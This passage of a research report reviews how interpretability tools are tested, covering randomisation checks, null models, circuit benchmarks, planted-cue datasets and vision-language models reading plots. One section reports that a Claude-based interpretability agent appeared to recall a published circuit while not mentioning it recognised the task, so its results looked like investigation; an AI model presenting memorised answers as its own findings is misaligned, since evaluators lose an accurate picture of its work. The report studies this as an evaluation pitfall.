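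Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from a picture of the whole object. In one, a network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, some images contained a digit and an added rectangle or circle, and one network had to classify the digit while another had to classify the added shape. In the third, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and labelled the pair according to whichever image belonged to a chosen group. Guided Backprop produced clearly different maps for trained and random networks in all three tasks. When the espresso determined the label, the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, whereas a random network's map covered both photographs.

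This is good evidence against the claim that Guided Backprop never depends on the model, although it consists of example maps that the researchers compared by eye. It helps less with debugging an ordinary digit classifier. If the trained and random maps are alike for that classifier, nobody can tell from the map whether training went well, even if the same method works on other tasks. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a method independent of the model is useless for debugging, but they argue that the test, done carefully, excludes too few methods to help anyone choose between the rest.

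Binder and colleagues became suspicious of the randomisation test because its results conflicted with those of an occlusion test. In the occlusion test, a program blurs patches of an image and checks whether the network's output changes most where the map has its highest values. Guided Backprop did worse than plain gradients, gradient times image and Integrated Gradients in the randomisation test, but clearly better than all three in the occlusion test.

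One reason is that the randomisation test rewards noise. If A and B are matching patches of the maps before and after randomisation, SSIM includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C₂) ÷ (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero on average. With variances of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the customary C₂ of 0.0009, the factor is then only about 0.01, which counts as an excellent result because it indicates a large change. A program that ignores the network and fills each map with new random numbers would therefore pass easily. Gradients in deep networks often resemble noise, so part of the plain gradient's success may come from this rather than from its dependence on what the network learned.

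The other reason concerns randomising from the top down. Suppose the network is g(φ(x)), where the lower layers compute φ(x) from the image x and the upper layers, g, turn that into an output. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, no choice of g can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave that pixel blank whether g is trained or random. Binder and colleagues randomised everything above layer 12 of VGG-16, another photograph classifier. In the maps, the outline of a fish stayed prominent and the surface of a lake stayed blank. Networks with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, keep even more of their original behaviour. In one such network, the scores for the 1,000 classes after a layer was randomised were still clearly correlated with the original scores, so a faithful map should not have changed much.

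This argument explains why maps should stay similar while the lower layers are still trained. It is much weaker once every layer is random, because no trained φ remains. Adebayo and colleagues found that Guided Backprop maps did not change even then. Binder and colleagues object to using the test as the only criterion, and especially to ranking methods by how much their maps change, but they don't dispute that a good method should be sensitive to the model. No change under complete randomisation is still a good reason to investigate a method.

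### Faults that a randomisation test misses

A picture can depend on the trained weights and still mislead its viewers. Suppose a program has an indexing error and computes the gradient for "antelope" when the user asks about "gazelle". Randomising the weights still changes the map, so the program passes the randomisation test. A correct map also passes, even if a viewer draws too strong a conclusion from it.

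Attention patterns have this problem as well. Randomising the weights of the positional head described earlier will almost certainly remove its stripe. This would show that the stripe depends on training, but not that the head is an induction head.

People can also manipulate saliency maps deliberately. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes work by Dombrowski and colleagues, who constructed images for which a network's output stayed the same while its saliency map changed arbitrarily. The maps still came from the trained network's gradients, so someone who only checked that they changed with the weights would have no reason to suspect them.

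### Sparse autoencoders trained on random networks

Similar tests of sparse autoencoders have raised doubts about scores that researchers use to judge them. In symbols, a sparse autoencoder approximates a model's activations, x, as a sum

x ≈ Σ zⱼdⱼ,

where each dⱼ is a direction that stands for one feature, zⱼ is how active that feature is, and most of the zⱼ are zero. To find out what a feature represents, a researcher usually looks at the passages in which it is most active. If they all concern legal contracts, it is natural to conclude that the model has a feature for legal contracts.

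An autoencoder may have tens of thousands of features, so researchers often automate this inspection. A language model reads the passages where a feature is most active and writes a short description of the feature, such as "legal terms". A language model then uses the description to predict where the feature is active in other passages. The accuracy of these predictions is the feature's auto-interpretability score.

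Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, calculated such scores for language models with no training. They used the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on the activations of several versions of each model:

- the normal trained model
- the model as it was before training began
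- a model with new random weights of the same average size and spread as the trained ones
- the same, but with the trained word representations left in place
- a control in which every occurrence of a token received a new random representation, so that the model could not recognise repeated words.

They scored 100 features from each autoencoder. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The trained and random scores were further apart in the smaller models, which may help explain why earlier researchers, working with one-layer transformers, could use the scores to tell trained models from random ones.

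The control suggests why random networks score so well. A random network still turns each occurrence of "contract" into related activations, because it starts from the same representation every time. An autoencoder can learn a feature for that token, and a language model can describe it correctly. The passages, the description and the score may all be accurate, but they don't show that the network has learned anything about contracts.

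Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the activity that falls on token i. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract. In random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. The measure can't identify abstract features by itself, however, because the control had consistently high entropy even though its features represented nothing. It is useful only together with a score that the control fails.

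### Randomising the tool instead of the model

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model trained and randomised parts of the autoencoder. Most of their results are for Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features in each autoencoder. In one version, the directions dⱼ were random and fixed, so training could change only which inputs activated each feature. In another, the weights that determine when a feature responds were random and fixed, so training could change only the feature's threshold and direction. In a third, the directions started out random, and training could move them only a limited distance from where they began.

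The third version came close to a normal autoencoder on all four measures. It accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in the model's activations, compared with 85 per cent for the normal autoencoder. The descriptions of its features were 87 per cent accurate, compared with 90 per cent; guessing would give 50 per cent. Its best single feature for a concept, such as positive sentiment, identified that concept with an accuracy of 0.69, compared with 0.72. The last measure tests whether editing features can change one fact without changing others, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its inhabitants speak French. The restricted version scored 0.73 on this test and the normal one 0.72.

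But the directions in the third version are only partly random, because the autoencoder can still learn a good deal by adjusting them. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which allows it to turn by up to 37 degrees. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in such a space are almost always nearly at right angles. If training turns a random direction 37 degrees towards another direction, their cosine similarity therefore rises from about 0 to about 0.6.

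The fully fixed versions are a stricter comparison, and they did noticeably worse on some measures. They accounted for only about 60 per cent of the variation in activations. The version with fixed directions scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on the editing test. When the weights that control activity were fixed, only about 30 per cent of features had descriptions more than 70 per cent accurate. However, random directions did as well as trained ones at identifying concepts, and both scored 0.70 at one setting. Korznikov and colleagues think this happens because some of the tens of thousands of features will match any given concept by chance. This is the selection problem described earlier for attention heads, on a larger scale.

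The results are a good reason to distrust high scores reported without a random baseline. They don't show that sparse autoencoders learn nothing. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the measures, not of the method, and suggest that a new design should have to beat these baselines by a clear margin.

### Null models

A random network is a null model, a system known to lack the mechanism a researcher is looking for. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found regions in the salmon's brain that supposedly predicted the emotions in the photographs. The neuroscientists had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

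The paper includes a similar picture for BERT, a language model, with all its weights randomised. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and broke each layer's activations down into principal components, the directions in which they vary most. They then made a grid with a cell for each component in each layer, and coloured a cell if the correlation between its activity and whether the review was positive passed the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. Several cells were coloured, although the network had learned nothing about film reviews. In a grid of 600 cells with no real relationships, about 30 would be coloured on average. The researchers deliberately did not correct for the number of tests, and they call this the easy case because a standard correction should remove the false findings.

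It is harder to tell whether a probe's results depend on the trained model. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as sentiment, from a network's activations. They often plot its accuracy layer by layer and compare it with guessing. But a probe can also beat guessing on a network with random weights, because the activations still carry information about which words are in the sentence, and words such as "terrible" reveal the sentiment.

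The proposed solution is to run the entire analysis on B random networks as well. If k of them do at least as well as the trained one, then

p = (1 + k) ÷ (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even a small number can be enough for the usual threshold. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three experiments with 100 random networks each:

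| What the probe predicts | Model | What was random | Layers that beat the random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | All weights | None |
| Part of speech | BERT | All weights | Middle layers |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160m | All weights except word representations | Final layers |

In the sentiment experiment, the probe did far better than guessing on every layer of the trained model. At the 5 per cent threshold, a result of "none" means that for every layer, at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as BERT or better. The probe's accuracy was therefore poor evidence that BERT had learned about sentiment. BERT may still have learned something about it, and its advantage did grow in later layers.

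The geographical experiment separates what the word representations contain from what the later layers add. A probe on the word representations alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38 per cent, while the trained layers raised it slightly, and by the end of the network the difference between trained and random layers was statistically clear. Most of the effect was therefore already present in the input, but someone who compared the final layer only with guessing would have credited all of it to the network's computation.

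Researchers need to say which null model they used, because the choice determines what the comparison tests. To test for an induction stripe, for example, someone could compare the highest stripe score among GPT-2's 144 heads with the highest score from each of 20 randomised copies. Taking the highest score from every model accounts for the selection of the best head. But small random weights produce nearly even attention, so the copies' scores are easy to exceed, and even a trained head that only attends to fixed positions would exceed them. A copy of the model saved early in training may be a better null model if it already has heads that attend to fixed positions but none that do induction.

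### Random circuits

Researchers also use null models to test circuit diagrams. A circuit is a small part of a network that supposedly performs a task, drawn as a set of components and the connections between them. The circuit for induction, for instance, connects a previous-token head to an induction head. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers, and two from artificial models whose correct circuits were known. They began with three strict requirements:

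- *Equivalence*: the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other about half the time. The test allows a deviation of up to 10 percentage points.
- *Independence*: once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to that of the full model.
- *Minimality*: every connection should matter. To judge this, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and measured how much it mattered when they removed a connection from one of those.

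The artificial circuits met the requirements. The induction circuit met independence and minimality but not equivalence, and a circuit for completing code documentation met only minimality. Two circuits in GPT-2 failed all three requirements. One identifies who receives an object in a sentence, and the other chooses a later year to complete a date range.

A circuit passes these tests when they detect no fault, so a test too weak to detect faults would also pass a faulty circuit. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss real faults. The two circuits that passed at least one test also came from very small models.

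The researchers then compared each circuit with 100 random ones to see which reproduced the full model's behaviour more closely. The two GPT-2 circuits had failed every strict test, but they matched the model significantly better than random circuits with 90 per cent of its connections, so they were far from arbitrary. They also contained unnecessary parts, since Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections from the date circuit and about a fifth from the other with little effect on how well they matched the model.

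Removing a circuit from the model was a less reliable test. When the researchers removed either GPT-2 circuit by replacing its activations with those from a similar but altered sentence, this did more damage than replacing all of the model's activations. The effect disappeared when they set the activations to zero instead, so it came from the method of removal.

A circuit can beat every random alternative and still be only one of several that reproduce the model's output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. Two components, A and B, both copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. If a researcher switches off either component, the other still reproduces the output. A diagram showing only A and one showing only B pass the same test, and neither is simpler than the other. To find the complete circuit, the researcher has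 to set each component to 1 in turn while the input is 0. The output becomes 1 both times, which shows that both components belong in the diagram. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal such duplicates.

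## Where can a trustworthy expected pattern come from?

An automated test is only as reliable as the expected pattern it uses. For an induction head, that pattern follows from the definition and the input text. For a randomised network, the tool should find nothing. Many other questions have no such ready answer, such as which parts of a model add two numbers or which pixels led a model to diagnose arthritis. For these, testers use models built to contain a known mechanism, data with a planted cue, human labels, or explanations published by other researchers. Of these sources, built models depend least on assumptions about the network under test, and published explanations depend on them most.

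### Models with a known mechanism

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. One example program calculates, at each position in a text, the share of tokens so far that are the letter x. It marks every x with 1 and every other token with 0, then averages the marks up to and including each position. For "x a c x", the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

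Tracr builds a graph of the program's operations and finds the values each can take. It turns the marking step into an MLP layer, which processes each position separately, and the averaging step into an attention head. It then assigns these parts to layers and generates the weights, giving each variable its own directions in the model's activations. A tester therefore knows in advance that the head should spread its attention evenly over the tokens so far, and an attention plot that shows anything else is wrong.

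Compiled models look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and a tool might work on them only for that reason. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a projection that compresses the activations into fewer dimensions. The x-counting model kept its accuracy when they reduced it from 14 dimensions to 6. A compressed model for sorting numbers was also almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original. It stored each number's target position as a quantity in one dimension, while the original used a separate dimension for each position. The program no longer described the model exactly, so making the model more realistic left the tester without a known answer.

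In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train ordinary-looking networks while forcing them to follow a chosen circuit. They assign each part of a Tracr program to a part of the new network, then use interchange interventions, which replace a component's activations with those it has on another input. Suppose an MLP layer is assigned to mark the x's. On "x a", the correct output at the second position is 1/2. If the marks come from "a a" instead, the program outputs 0, so they train the network to output 0 when they make the same swap in its MLP layer.

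This isn't enough to fix the circuit, because components with no assigned role can still influence the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore swap their activations too, and penalise any change in the answer. In simplified form, the training minimises

error without swaps + error after swaps inside the circuit + λ × error after swaps outside it,

where λ is between 0.4 and 10 for the main models. Training continues until the network passes every check of both kinds on a validation set. The collection has 86 models, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of working out who receives an object in a sentence.

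To test a circuit-finding tool, a program runs it to score every connection in the network, then calculates the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) from those scores. If every true connection is paired with every false one, the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the true connection has the higher score. Three true connections and five false ones make 15 pairs, so a tool that orders 12 of them correctly has an AUROC of 0.8. Random scores give about 0.5 on average.

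Gupta and colleagues compared five tools on 16 of the models. ACDC, which intervenes on connections to find which ones matter, clearly beat Subnetwork Probing, which learns which parts of the model can be switched off. Earlier researchers had compared the same two tools using circuits worked out by hand and found no clear difference.

The known circuits also have weaknesses. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero, some components outside the circuit affected the output. They concede that the circuits may not be entirely correct, though many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. They also found that the networks had unusually small gradients, possibly because they had been trained to perfection. Subnetwork Probing relies on gradients, so the way the test models were made may partly explain its poor result.

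### Data with a planted cue

A benchmark builder can also control the training data without fixing the network's mechanism. *Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) describes two earlier image benchmarks of this kind. BAM pastes objects onto natural backgrounds, so a researcher can make a background predict the label. CLEVR-XAI pairs artificial scenes with questions and checks whether a saliency map highlights the object the question is about. The question determines which object matters for the right answer, but a model may have reached that answer another way.

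Two4Two generates pictures of two abstract animals, Peaky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks. They differ in whether their arms sit further in or further out. The researcher can make colour or rotation predict the animal as well, and can let the arm positions overlap so that the arms alone don't always identify it. Colour or rotation can then help a classifier tell the animals apart, but this doesn't prove that the classifier uses it. Because the software controls each property separately, a researcher can check by rendering the same animal in another colour and seeing whether the prediction changes.

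Schuessler and colleagues showed 30 people a grid of images sorted by a classifier's scores and asked which properties the classifier was using. Most participants (83 per cent) identified the arms, but only 43 per cent identified the colour cue and 47 per cent the rotation cue. Participants had no saliency maps, so these figures are a baseline that an explanation method should beat.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured directly whether their models used the cue. They worked with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class. They then took images without the cue that a model had assigned to other classes, added the cue, and counted how often the prediction switched:

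spurious score = P(model predicts the cue's class after the cue is added).

They called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class.

They then compared saliency maps with a mask showing only the cue, using the structural similarity index described earlier. These are the average similarities for images with a tag:

| Method | Hands, spurious model | Hands, normal model | Knees, spurious model | Knees, normal model | Dogs, spurious model | Dogs, normal model |
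|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps of spurious models highlighted the tag, but so did the maps of models that ignored it. With plain gradients on dog images, the normal model's maps matched the tag better than the spurious model's did. A viewer who expects a model to rely on the tag would therefore see that expectation confirmed in either case. None of the methods reliably revealed a blurred background, even when the researchers were looking for it.

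The mask may be too strict as an expected answer. A high spurious score shows that the tag is usually enough to change a prediction, but the model may also use the bones in the hand. A faithful map would then highlight both and score lower for including the bones. This doesn't explain the false alarms, because a faithful map wouldn't highlight the tag if the model ignored it.

The main question was whether users would discover a cue they did not already suspect. Such users may only have ordinary images, without the tag. On hand X-rays without the tag, the spurious and normal models' maps had similarities of 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods, which is weak by the researchers' rule of thumb, and 0.75 for Guided Backprop. But a user with only one model has no second map for comparison, and a difference between two maps wouldn't suggest a hospital tag that isn't in the images.

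Two other kinds of explanation had a similar limitation. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a user-specified concept. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers included them as concepts, but its results for the other concepts did not distinguish the spurious model from the normal one. Influence functions rank training images by their effect on a prediction. They tended to rank images with the cue highly, but only if the user chose a test image that contained it.

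In a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, Adebayo and colleagues warned one group about possible spurious cues and did not warn the other. Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Without explanations, the median rating for the spurious model was 4 in both groups. Among unwarned participants, it fell to 3 with each kind of explanation, so the explanations made people more cautious but did not make them reject the model. Among warned participants, the median was 2 with TCAV but still 3 with SmoothGrad and influence functions.

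*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may reveal unknown cues, and proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task. A favourable score would not contradict the user study, because an explanation can carry information about a cue without a person noticing it.

### Labels drawn by people

Planting a cue takes work, and many image collections already come with outlines or boxes around the objects. The pointing game uses these as the expected answer. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) uses it to evaluate a new method for making such maps. A program finds the highest point of each map and counts a hit if it falls on the labelled object. The score is

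hits ÷ (hits + misses).

Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise wolves by the snow around them. A developer tests two mapping tools on 100 photographs, 80 of which have a wolf in the centre, and counts how often each tool's map peaks on the wolf. The first tool is faithful to the classifier and its map peaks on the snow in 95 photographs, so it scores 5 per cent. The second ignores the classifier and its map always peaks in the centre, so it scores 80 per cent. The developer would keep the second tool and never learn that the classifier relies on snow.

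This repeats the earlier mistake of expecting the heat to fall on the dog, this time in an automated test. Automation makes the comparison consistent and lets it cover thousands of images, but it doesn't check whether the expectation is correct.

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, distinguishes four cases, since the model and the mapping method can each be sound or flawed. A viewer who judges by plausibility reaches the correct conclusion only when both are sound.

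The pointing game is more useful if the developer first shows that the model relies on the labelled object. For example, they could replace the backgrounds and keep only photographs for which the prediction hardly changes. They would also need a baseline for chance, because if the objects cover 40 per cent of the image on average, randomly placed peaks will score about 40 per cent.

### Published explanations

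For language models, there is rarely anything to draw a box around. A tester can instead check whether a tool reproduces an explanation that researchers have already published. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, examined this standard by building an automated researcher and comparing it with six earlier circuit analyses:

| Task | Model | Components in the circuit | Published groups |
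|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives an object (IOI) | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Who receives an object (IOI) | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
| Completing acronyms | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Colours of objects | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Tracking what is in which box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

The system received the circuit's components and 20 example texts. For each component, an agent based on the language model Claude Opus 4.1 proposed hypotheses, looked at attention patterns, swapped activations between texts and revised its hypotheses. It then described what the component did. The agent made about 14 tool calls per component. Claude grouped components with similar descriptions, and another language model, GPT-5, matched the descriptions to the published ones.

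The results looked competitive with the human analyses but did not consistently match them. A simpler system did about as well. It received a fixed set of results and wrote its description in one pass, without being able to design experiments. Comparing only the final answers therefore gave the agent no credit for investigating and couldn't show whether doing so had helped.

Some of the published answers were also doubtful. Earlier researchers had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support this. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. The label may still be reasonable for the sentences in the original analysis, but a replication test would count the agent's description of its own results as an error.

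The agent might also have known the answers already. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the heads and their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of recalling the circuit. Claude's knowledge of the circuit was easy to miss during the analysis because it didn't mention recognising the task, mostly avoided the published terms and gave imperfect answers. On the box-tracking task, Claude showed no sign of knowing the paper but guessed an algorithm similar to the published one.

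To find out how much the systems relied on evidence, the researchers corrupted the experimental results:

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result.

Both systems did much worse when α rose above 0.7, so memory alone can't explain their performance. Below 0.7 they lost little accuracy, perhaps because they remembered the answers or because they still recognised the real pattern under the noise. A tester could rule out remembered answers by compiling a new Tracr program, which would have no published description.

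Haklay and colleagues propose a check that doesn't need a published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. They separately swap the weights that control where the heads attend and those that control what the heads copy, then average the two resulting changes in output to get a distance between the heads. A good grouping puts heads with small distances between them in the same group, which they measure with the silhouette score, on a scale from −1 to 1.

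The published groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21 on the five tasks tested, compared with −0.28 to −0.18 for random groups. The best automatic grouping scored higher than the published one on acronyms (0.30 compared with 0.16) but lower on box tracking (−0.08 compared with 0.17). The check doesn't depend on human opinion about the heads, but it covers only the grouping, so swapping the descriptions of two groups would not change the score.

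### Do results on built models carry over?

An obvious objection to Tracr and InterpBench is that their models are too simple, since each performs one small task while a language model performs many tasks with the same weights. Lindner and colleagues accept that success on compiled models is only a minimum requirement. Gupta and colleagues call their benchmark a worst-case analysis and argue that tools that fail on it won't give faithful results on the most advanced language models.

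The objection matters little when researchers use built models to find bugs. If a plotting tool shifts attention by one column, the error will appear on a model that counts x's as well as on a large one. The objection matters much more when researchers want to know whether a method measures the right thing or which method is best.

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) test interpretability methods on ordinary trained models with up to eight billion parameters. The tasks are indirect object identification (IOI), arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. They chose the last two because interpretability researchers had hardly studied them, and they keep a private test set to discourage tuning to the benchmark.

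Nobody knows the true circuits in these models, so the benchmark measures how well a proposed circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. It replaces the activations of everything outside the circuit C with those from an altered input. If m is the difference in score between the right answer and the altered input's answer, the circuit's faithfulness is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(N) − m(∅)),

where N is the full model and ∅ is an empty circuit. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer as strongly as the full model does. The program calculates f for circuits containing between 0.1 and 100 per cent of the connections. The area between the resulting curve and the line f = 1 is the circuit-model distance (CMD), which is zero for a perfect method.

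Mueller and colleagues also trained a model with a known IOI circuit, following InterpBench. This makes it possible to compare results on built and ordinary models:

| Method | Known circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, CMD | Llama-3.1, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run |
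| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

Exact edge patching replaces the activation passing through one connection at a time and measures the effect. It did worse than random scores on the known circuit but had the best result on GPT-2. Attribution patching estimates the same effects from gradients. The information flow routes method compares what one component writes with what the next one reads, without any interventions. Attribution patching and information flow routes tied on the known circuit, but on Llama-3.1 attribution patching was almost perfect and information flow routes was worse than random.

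So, contrary to the worst-case argument, a method that does poorly on a built model doesn't always do poorly on an ordinary one, and a good result on a built model doesn't guarantee success. The comparison involves only one built model and two different measures, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may have done worse because it was so slow that they had to use fewer examples. Still, someone choosing between the last two methods using the known circuit alone would have had no reason to prefer the better one.

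The measure for ordinary models compares the circuit with the model's output, so it can't distinguish the real circuit from others that produce the same output, as in the earlier example of two components that can replace each other. Methods also did better when they used the same kind of altered input as the evaluation, as Mueller and colleagues expected.

MIB's other track tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable, and the expected answer comes from a human hypothesis. For addition, the hypothesis is that the model carries the one. In 17 + 25, the units add up to more than 9, so a one is carried. If a method has found where the model stores this variable, replacing that value with the value from 30 + 47, where nothing carries, should change the answer from 42 to 32. The methods did no better than chance on Gemma-2 and only slightly better on Llama-3.1. Mueller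 and colleagues point out that the models may have no such variable. A low score can therefore mean that the method failed or that the hypothesis was wrong.

Later entrants improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition built on MIB, says that combining several circuit-finding methods helped, as did filtering out components with unstable effects. On the variable track, methods that trained a more flexible, non-linear mapping of the model's activations did substantially better. Such a mapping may find variables that simpler methods miss, but its flexibility also makes it more able to produce the expected answer by itself. Running it on a randomised copy of the model would show how much of the improvement comes from that flexibility.

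## Can a vision-language model do the looking?

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text, so a developer can show it a plot and ask whether the plot looks right. It can inspect thousands of plots in the time a person needs for a few. But in published tests, these models misread simple plots, often gave the answer that is usually true instead of the one the picture showed, and sometimes reached the right answer from a wrong reading. The tests used scatter plots, ordinary charts, altered pictures and figures from scientific papers. None was designed to test attention patterns or saliency maps, so the error rates only roughly indicate how well models would read interpretability visualisations.

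### Generate, render, inspect, revise

Coding agents are language models that can write programs, run them and react to the results. *VisCoder2* (2025) argues that plotting suits them well because the finished figure shows at once whether the code ran and whether the result is what the user wanted. The usual loop has four steps:

1. A model writes plotting code in response to a request.
2. The computer runs the code and returns either a picture or an error message.
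3. A vision-language model receives the picture with a prompt, and replies with a verdict or a list of problems.
4. The first model changes the code, and the loop repeats until the inspecting model has no more objections or the attempts run out.

VisEditAgent, from *VisEditBench* (2026), follows this plan to edit existing charts. It starts from the chart's code and picture, the user's instruction and the purpose of the edit. It then writes several versions, picks the best one based on whether the code runs and on "visual alignment", and refines it using error messages and feedback on the picture.

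The inspection step usually covers less than its name suggests. *Generating Statistical Charts with Validation-Driven LLM Workflows* (2026) describes a similar loop and states that its checks test for charts that are unreadable or unsuited to their purpose, but don't guarantee that the data are correct. Such checks would pass a legible plot of the wrong attention head.

The result depends heavily on the prompt in step three. A developer checking an induction head could ask the model to describe the plot, to list any faults, or to confirm that there is a stripe two places below the main diagonal. The last prompt reveals the answer the developer hopes for. The first two prompts avoid this, but a model without information about where the stripe belongs can't detect that it is one column out.

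Repeating the loop makes a wrong approval more likely than a single inspection would. Suppose the inspecting model wrongly approves a faulty picture with probability q, the revisions never remove the fault, and the verdicts are independent. The chance that the picture gets through within k rounds is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

With q = 0.2 and five rounds, this is about 67 per cent. The revisions can also make the problem worse. If the feedback is that the stripe is too faint, the easiest change is to lower the top of the colour scale, which produces the saturated plot described earlier.

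### Reading simple plots

Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, tested three openly available models on simple scatter plots. Each plot had between one and 16 points at whole-number coordinates, and every point had its own combination of shape and colour. The models had to count the points, give the coordinates of one, work out the distance between two, find the highest or lowest, and calculate the average position.

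InternVL3 got 69.3 per cent of the answers right, LLaVA-OneVision 55.7 per cent and LLaMA-3.2 55 per cent. All three always counted a single point correctly and never counted 16 points correctly. An attention plot for two copies of a 50-token block has 5,050 cells on or below the main diagonal, although a viewer can look for a stripe without counting them all.

To find out where the information was lost, the researchers trained probes on the models' activations. The probes recovered the coordinates of every point with 100 per cent accuracy from the part of each model that processes the image. Accuracy was lower in the part that produces the text, and it dropped sharply for LLaVA-OneVision. Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is the handover between the two parts. They note that a successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

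Further training on 100,000 examples made the models more accurate, but not accurate enough. They then scored between 77.7 and 85.9 per cent on a test that also included harder questions about correlations, clusters and outliers. These models are fairly small, with between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and larger or newer ones may read such plots much better.

### When the usual answer wins

A model can also misread a picture because the picture resembles something familiar. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered pictures of well-known things, for example by giving a dog a fifth leg or the Adidas logo a fourth stripe, and asked neutral questions such as how many legs the animal has. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was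 17.05 per cent, and 75.70 per cent of their answers would have been right for the normal version. People working under a time limit scored between about 45 and 96 per cent.

The researchers also asked yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" This is close to asking whether a plot shows the expected pattern. The models said yes to every unaltered picture but correctly said no to only 25.11 per cent of the altered ones. In the odds formula from the start of this report, the chance of approval is 1 for a sound picture and about 0.75 for a faulty one, so an approval multiplies the odds of "no fault" by only about 1.3.

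That figure may not apply directly to attention plots. Many texts and photographs show that dogs have four legs, but few documents describe the induction stripe, so a model has less prior knowledge of it to rely on. But one of the tasks required no outside knowledge. Vo and colleagues drew grids of between 6 by 6 and 12 by 12 cells, in which the number of circles or tally marks rose steadily from the edge to the centre. They altered one cell and asked models what it contained. The models were right 22.44 per cent of the time, and 43.45 per cent of their answers fitted the surrounding pattern instead. An induction stripe with one cell missing or out of place would present a similar problem.

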